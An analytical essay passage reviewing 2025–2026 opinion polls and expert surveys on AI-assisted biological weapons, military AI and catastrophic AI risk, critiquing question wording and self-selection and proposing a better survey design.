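Few public polls mention both AI and biological weapons. One of the most direct questions comes from *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress. It asked in September 2025 whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure.

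Someone who expected AI to blackmail people but never to help with a weapon could reasonably have said yes, as could someone who thought only of chemical weapons. Because the question used the word "could", even a forecaster who thinks an attack very unlikely could have said yes. The 63 per cent is therefore the share who think some serious misuse is possible, not the share who worry about biological weapons.

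Demand Progress mentioned biological weapons again in a question about who should pay when AI causes harm. Fifty-nine per cent thought people should be able to hold AI companies liable, and 20 per cent thought Congress should protect the companies. But only the second option included an example of harm, in which AI helps someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. That alarming example probably made the option less popular, so the result is a poor measure of opinion on either liability or weapons.

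The most detailed recent polling is *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Biological weapons appear in several of the survey's policy questions, always alongside other dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

| Policy in a question that mentions biological weapons | In favour | Against, or preferred the alternative | Not sure |
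|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| More focus on safety review than on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| A permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing centre | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Government safety testing of AI models | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 19% |

These are policy preferences, and a voter who had never heard of the biological risk, or who cared only about cyberattacks, could support all five. Every question mentions biological weapons, yet support ranges from 55 to 78 per cent, so other features of the questions clearly affect support. The last three, for example, also included opponents' arguments.

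Mentioning biological weapons doesn't seem to guarantee extra support either. In the same poll, 65 per cent supported a formal safety review of advanced models when the question mentioned only "serious risks", while 59 per cent supported government testing when the question listed biological weapons and other threats. The two policies differ, so the gap may not be due to the wording. AIPI could test the effect of the wording by asking everyone about the same policy and mentioning biological weapons to a random half of them.

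### Polls on misuse in 2026

In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 April, 76 per cent of Americans thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to "provide instructions for making weapons". Seven per cent thought they should be, and the rest did not know or preferred not to say. The question did not specify a type of weapon, so some people may have been thinking of guns or bombs.

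This may explain why more people, 86 per cent, wanted to stop AI from giving instructions for making illegal drugs. A virus that could start a pandemic is far more dangerous than most illegal drugs, but Americans can often make a gun at home legally. Each person saw only ten of the 15 items on YouGov's list, so about 720 people answered each one. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but a gap of ten percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The question measures what people want to prohibit, and someone can oppose weapons instructions on principle without expecting anyone to use them.

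Two September polls measured fear more directly. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent autonomous agents. Two per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 per cent had no opinion.

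Someone worried about AI-made biological weapons would probably choose the answer about humans, but so would someone worried about scams, surveillance or cyberattacks. The 52 per cent figure is therefore only a very loose upper limit on the share whose main fear is biological weapons. Autonomous weapons are even harder to classify, because an army that launches a drone is using AI to do harm, but a drone that chooses its own victims may also sound like an autonomous agent.

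A forced-choice question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A person who rates their fear of human misuse at 9 out of 10 and of AI agents at 8 gives the same answer as someone who rates them 2 and 1. The Quinnipiac result is therefore compatible with the CBS finding that most people worry about AI acting on its own.

Most voters also expect foreign actors to misuse AI. MacKenzie, in *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*, reports that 76 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned the poll. Because it did not limit "harm" to weapons, the result, like Quinnipiac's, shows widespread fear of misuse but not what kind of misuse people have in mind.

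### News coverage and opinion during 2026

Several newsworthy events involving AI and biology took place in the second half of 2026. The study of bacteriophage genomes written by AI appeared in August, and Anthropic published its report on possible weapons research in September. The American DNA screening policy followed in November, and Guterres warned about biological weapons in December. Coverage probably grew as a result, but no public count of the stories appears to exist, so the size of any increase is unknown.

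Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the possibility of AI escaping human control has become a more pressing concern, and that data centres are prominent in major election races. In their October poll, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One truck driver told them his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own.

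A few pollsters have repeated the same general question about AI over time, including Quinnipiac, Gallup (with Bentley University), and Rutgers (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026).

| Share of Americans who | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
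| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Say they are angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |

Negative views became more common between 2025 and 2026. Fox News found that the share of voters concerned about AI had risen from 56 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

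The timing of the changes in the polls gives little reason to attribute them to news about biological weapons. The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's polls came before March 2026, and so before the events listed above. The two-point fall by September is well within the margin of error. Gallup's 2026 result only returned to about its 2023 level.

None of these questions could show whether people had learned about the biological risk in particular. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good because of job losses might read about Anthropic's report, become alarmed and still give the same answer. News coverage could therefore have raised awareness a lot without changing any result in the table.

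Dreksler and colleagues had already noted a lack of high-quality studies tracking opinion on AI over time. The Demand Progress question, which nobody appears to have repeated yet, would be an imperfect but usable baseline because it predates the events of 2026. If another 2,000 adults answered it in the same words, a change of more than about three percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

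### Military AI

Pollsters have asked much more specific questions about military AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51 per cent of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it. They were almost evenly divided on using AI for surveillance, with 45 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against, which suggests that some people accept AI for gathering information but not for choosing what to attack.

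Selecting targets could mean using an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system like Maven, and some respondents who opposed autonomous weapons might have accepted decision support. Quinnipiac conducted the interviews about three weeks after the war with Iran began, when the strike on the school in Minab was still recent news. It published no earlier result for the same question, so the poll can't show whether the war changed opinion.

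Young people were much more opposed to AI target selection than the oldest generation. Among adults born from 1997 onwards, 69 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent supported it, while the oldest generation supported it by 47 to 32 per cent. The two groups differed much less in their general concern about AI, at 78 and 72 per cent, so general concern is a poor guide to what people think about a particular military use.

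Many Americans also accept that a company may restrict what the armed forces do with its products, the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In early March, more people supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026). In a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

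Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other countries develop them first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, likewise found more support for autonomous weapons when researchers described the weapons as necessary and said that other countries or violent groups were developing them.

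People can support a ban on autonomous weapons and, without contradiction, want their own country to build them if a rival does. They may think it best if no country has these weapons, worse if every country has them, and worst if only a rival does.

Many people also dislike a machine making the decision to attack. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71 per cent preferred their country to fight with remotely operated weapons rather than lethal autonomous ones, and 60 per cent said they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. The poll is too old to be a good guide to current opinion, but the second result suggests that people are not only worried about their own soldiers losing control of their weapons.

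*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These people may see AI as powerful and expect rivals to use it, or some may have rated the risk highly simply because they think AI is important. The study surveyed people only once, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. It concluded that worries about "killer robots" are real but do not extend to military AI in general. A government could therefore find broad support for AI that detects threats and still face strong opposition to AI that chooses whom to kill.

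## How far public and expert views differ, and why

No published survey appears to compare how the public and biosecurity specialists answer the same question about AI and biological weapons. Several compare the public with AI specialists, mostly on broader questions. Their results seem to conflict at first, because the public feels worse about AI than the specialists do but considers an AI disaster less likely.

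### Surveys that questioned both groups

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If the risk is the same every year, the experts' figure is equivalent to about 3.9 per cent a year and the public's to about 1.7 per cent.

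Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, of which biological attacks are only one form. None of the results the institute highlighted from this survey concerns biological weapons alone. Its 2025 study of epidemics did cover them, but only experts and superforecasters took part.

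The Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the public was much more pessimistic about AI overall, but that the two groups were about equally worried about false information and biased decisions. About six in ten adults and 56 per cent of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

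*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,260 responses to a University College London survey of AI researchers in 92 countries with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

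| Question | AI specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major AI-caused harm by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 62% (median) | 35% (median) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and colleagues) | 15% | 51% |
| Very worried about job losses (McClain and colleagues) | 25% | 56% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information (McClain and colleagues) | 70% | 66% |
| Think AI's risks outweigh its benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% | 28% |

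Someone can expect a disaster and still think AI will do more good than harm, so the first row need not contradict the others. Specialists expect much faster AI progress than the public does, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and faster progress could bring both more cures and more accidents. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Asking people whether they are worried about AI therefore reveals little about how likely they think a particular catastrophe is.

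The evidence on autonomous weapons is thinner. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked 1,100 citizens and 119 AI specialists about scenarios that included such weapons. According to osna.fm's *Expert Consensus Suggests AI Risks Are Undervalued Compared to Public Concern*, the specialists thought AI's abilities more likely to materialise, more useful and less dangerous than the citizens did, but this describes the scenarios overall, not weapons specifically.

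Public and expert views look closer on policy. In the survey of security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10 per cent were opposed. Majorities of Americans have also supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Different kinds of expert

Pew's experts had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. They may know how models learn without knowing how to grow a virus. Virologists know how experiments fail but may not have followed the last year of AI progress. Biosecurity specialists study how attacks might happen and how to prevent them, but some have never worked in a laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 59 per cent of the 46 experts in the 2025 epidemic study reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24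 per cent in biosecurity alone and 17 per cent in laboratory biology alone.

These differences affect what people worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent, and 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Biological weapons had no category of their own, although some answers about malicious use may have mentioned them. AI researchers in 2024 therefore seem to have brought up the subject about as rarely as the public did. (They answered before models had outscored virologists on troubleshooting tests.)

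Specialists in AI risk answer differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked to pick their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That category combines biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons with hacking, so the result doesn't show how many were concerned about biological weapons in particular.

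A survey comparing the public with experts could therefore find a large gap or almost none, depending on which experts it includes. No single profession is the right standard for biological weapons, because the risk depends on what models can do, how hard the laboratory work is and how many people want to attack. In the Massachusetts trial, virologists overestimated beginners' success by more than the other forecasters did, even though they would seem the best judges of laboratory work.

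### Is the public unaware, or are experts too alarmed?

The public and experts may differ because the public hasn't heard about the danger, or because the two groups have different expectations about AI progress. The panel's figures of 35 and 62 per cent fit the first explanation, as does the low priority people give to AI compared with other problems. But 35 per cent doesn't suggest complacency, and the second explanation may matter more. Without a poll that measures awareness of the biological risk, nobody can say how much of the gap more information would close.

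The opposite interpretation is that specialists exaggerate the risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* criticises headlines suggesting that chatbots let anyone build sophisticated weapons. Its reasons are largely those of the sceptics described earlier, that attacks are rare and require skill. One influential warning came from a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. A reader's comment on the article notes that the exercise had no comparison group using only web search, so it could not measure how much chatbots helped beyond what a search would provide.

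The Bulletin also objects that planning exercises often feature worst cases. In one such exercise, described in NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, technical and counter-terrorism specialists found a fictional AI-assisted pandemic "plausible" and deeply concerning. Experts can reasonably call a scenario plausible even if they think its chance is one in 10,000, so the finding does little to help estimate the risk.

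Comparing specialists with superforecasters partly tests whether specialists exaggerate, because superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy and not on the importance of any one danger. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, biological risk specialists put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.8 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). But the two groups gave similar estimates in the 2025 epidemic study, and in 2026 superforecasters thought a major AI-caused harm was more likely than experts did. Specialists may exaggerate the risk of the most extreme outcomes, but there is little sign that they exaggerate the risk of smaller ones.

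Both groups may also fear misuse but picture different kinds of it. The public and AI researchers agree about disinformation and cybercrime. Among the security practitioners, 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and in Quinnipiac's poll more Americans feared people using AI to do harm than feared AI agents acting alone. Someone who has received a scam call in a relative's cloned voice may worry about misuse as much as a specialist who has read a virology test, but want quite different laws.

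This last explanation fits the general surveys best. It does not settle whether the public underestimates the biological risk, because people can agree that misuse is the main problem and still disagree about how likely its worst form is.

### How much the wording explains

Surveys use "catastrophe" to mean very different things. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Their experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new, and 12 per cent if they took practical precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered AI-related catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of the world's population. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08 per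 cent chance by 2030 if AI progress was slow and 1 per cent if it was rapid.

The 21 per cent is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 80 per cent, the average is 12.5 per cent but the median is 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Much of this does not reach the public. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with experts' estimate of a roughly 20 per cent chance that AI will do enormous harm or become able to help with weapons, with a possible death toll in the millions. The article gives the full definition further down, but someone who reads only the opening would not learn that it also includes a very expensive cyberattack in which nobody died.

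Wording could account for much of the difference between surveys, since even forecasting specialists can misinterpret a question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after a critic, titotal, showed that it had misinterpreted a question asking people to predict others' later judgements. Wording is a weaker explanation for the gap between 62 and 35 per cent, because both groups were estimating the chance of the same event.

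### Everyday harms, secrecy and distrust

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). Deepfakes and job losses are in the news every week, but nobody can remember an AI-assisted epidemic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

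That explanation is plausible for extinction but less so for biological weapons, because almost everyone remembers COVID-19 and can easily imagine a pandemic. AI's part in causing one is harder to picture, which may be why respondents to Seismic's survey seemed to associate AI with preventing disease. The message test also measured what moves people to act, and someone can believe a warning without acting on it.

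Vivid examples can sway experts too. In Saeri and colleagues' study, relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity. The experts could choose top concerns from outside their own field, and they may have known about those risks mainly from the news.

Secrecy is a problem specific to biological weapons. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked about catastrophic pathogens in a separate survey, not in the main discussion, because they feared spreading dangerous information. Developers of biology tests withhold their most hazardous questions for the same reason. The public therefore hears warnings that a model is dangerous without seeing the evidence that persuaded specialists, and can't tell whether the warnings are well founded. Secrecy may help explain doubts about the biological risk, but not why the public also gives lower estimates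 for accidents and cyberattacks.

People may also discount warnings from companies that sell the technology. Saying that a model could help build a weapon makes it sound powerful, and it can support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Distrust could lead some people to dismiss a company's warning as advertising and others to take it as an admission that the technology is dangerous. Researchers could find out which reaction is more common by showing people the same warning, attributed at random to an AI company, a university virologist or a health agency.

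### Who chooses to answer

Specialists who already worry about a danger may be more willing to answer surveys about it. Saeri and colleagues found some of their experts through a public self-nomination form, and they acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than their field as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some participants in its epidemic study through workshops on AI and biosecurity. Pew, by contrast, drew its public sample from randomly chosen home addresses.

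A small difference in willingness to answer a survey can have a large effect on its results. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 specialists consider a risk serious, and that 15 per cent of those 200 answer a survey about it, compared with 3 per cent of the other 800. The survey would have 30 worried respondents and 24 unworried ones, so 56 per cent of respondents would consider the risk serious, compared with 20 per cent of all the specialists.

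Nobody knows whether the bias is that strong in practice. University College London's survey had a broad subject, invited people at random from a list of authors and found little concern about existential risk, as one would expect if narrower surveys attract worried people. But its respondents were AI researchers in general, who may really be less concerned than risk specialists. The survey may also have a bias of its own, because it analysed responses from only about 4 per cent of the people invited.

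Self-selection is probably the most serious weakness in the evidence on what experts think about biological weapons, but the superforecasters in the epidemic study gave similar estimates, which suggests that self-selection does not fully explain the experts' estimates.

### Whether to publicise the danger

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that governments act on AI when voters care about it, and that otherwise the outcome depends mainly on companies and officials. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as an example of publicity that made a danger politically important. Wider awareness of the biological risk might similarly help a DNA screening bill pass Congress, or protect spending on vaccines and disease surveillance when budgets are tight.

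Experts can also influence policy without the public, but policies that few voters know about are easy to abandon as well as to introduce. According to the Bulletin, reports that followed the exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped make senior policymakers aware of the issue. Later in 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned about AI and biological weapons, and President Joe Biden issued an order on AI that covered such weapons. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

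The most serious objection to publicity is that it could give attackers the idea. American warnings apparently helped to interest al-Qaeda in biological weapons. In a 1999 memo later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed the power of these weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made.

The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention, so the lesson applies mainly to warnings of that kind. A campaign could explain that a successful attack is unlikely but could be very destructive, and that screening and vaccines reduce the danger, without suggesting that a chatbot makes the work simple. That message would also be more accurate. Another general warning probably adds little, since major newspapers have been printing alarming headlines about AI and biological weapons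 since 2023. But keeping technical details secret is worthwhile, even if it makes the public harder to convince.

Publicity can also backfire if campaigners predict an imminent attack and none comes, because people may ignore later warnings. Fear could also turn people against vaccine research that uses dangerous viruses. The Bulletin warns that attention to AI could draw governments away from other biological threats. These risks are good reasons to emphasise defences that also work against natural outbreaks.

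### What a decisive survey would ask

A better survey would put the same questions to a random sample of the public and to separate samples of virologists, biosecurity specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters. The specialists would be drawn from lists of publications or professional members. The invitation would call it a survey about science and risk, and it would be short to reduce self-selection.

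The survey would ask what worries people about AI before mentioning any weapon. It would then ask how likely it is that someone will deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people within ten years, and how likely that would be if AI stopped improving today. The difference between the two answers would show how much risk people attribute to further AI progress. Respondents should be able to answer in odds, such as one in 1,000, because people unused to small percentages may write 1 per cent when they mean "almost never". Separate questions would cover accidents, natural outbreaks and autonomous weapons that choose human targets.

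A random half of each group would then read a one-page summary of the laboratory trials, the test scores and the sceptics' case, and everyone would give their estimates again. If the public's estimates moved most of the way to the specialists', lack of information would be a good explanation for the gap. If specialists chosen without regard to their views gave much lower estimates than those in earlier studies, self-selection in those studies would have made experts look more alarmed than they are. If all the groups gave similar estimates for an epidemic but named different worries at the start, they would differ mainly in which harms come to mind.

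The hardest part would be finding enough specialists. A survey needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. Parry and colleagues' study included 17 virologists. If only 3 per cent of those invited took part, as in the institute's 2025 study, recruiting 390 virologists alone would take about 13,000 invitations. A ten-minute questionnaire sent by a professional society that its members trust might need far fewer invitations.
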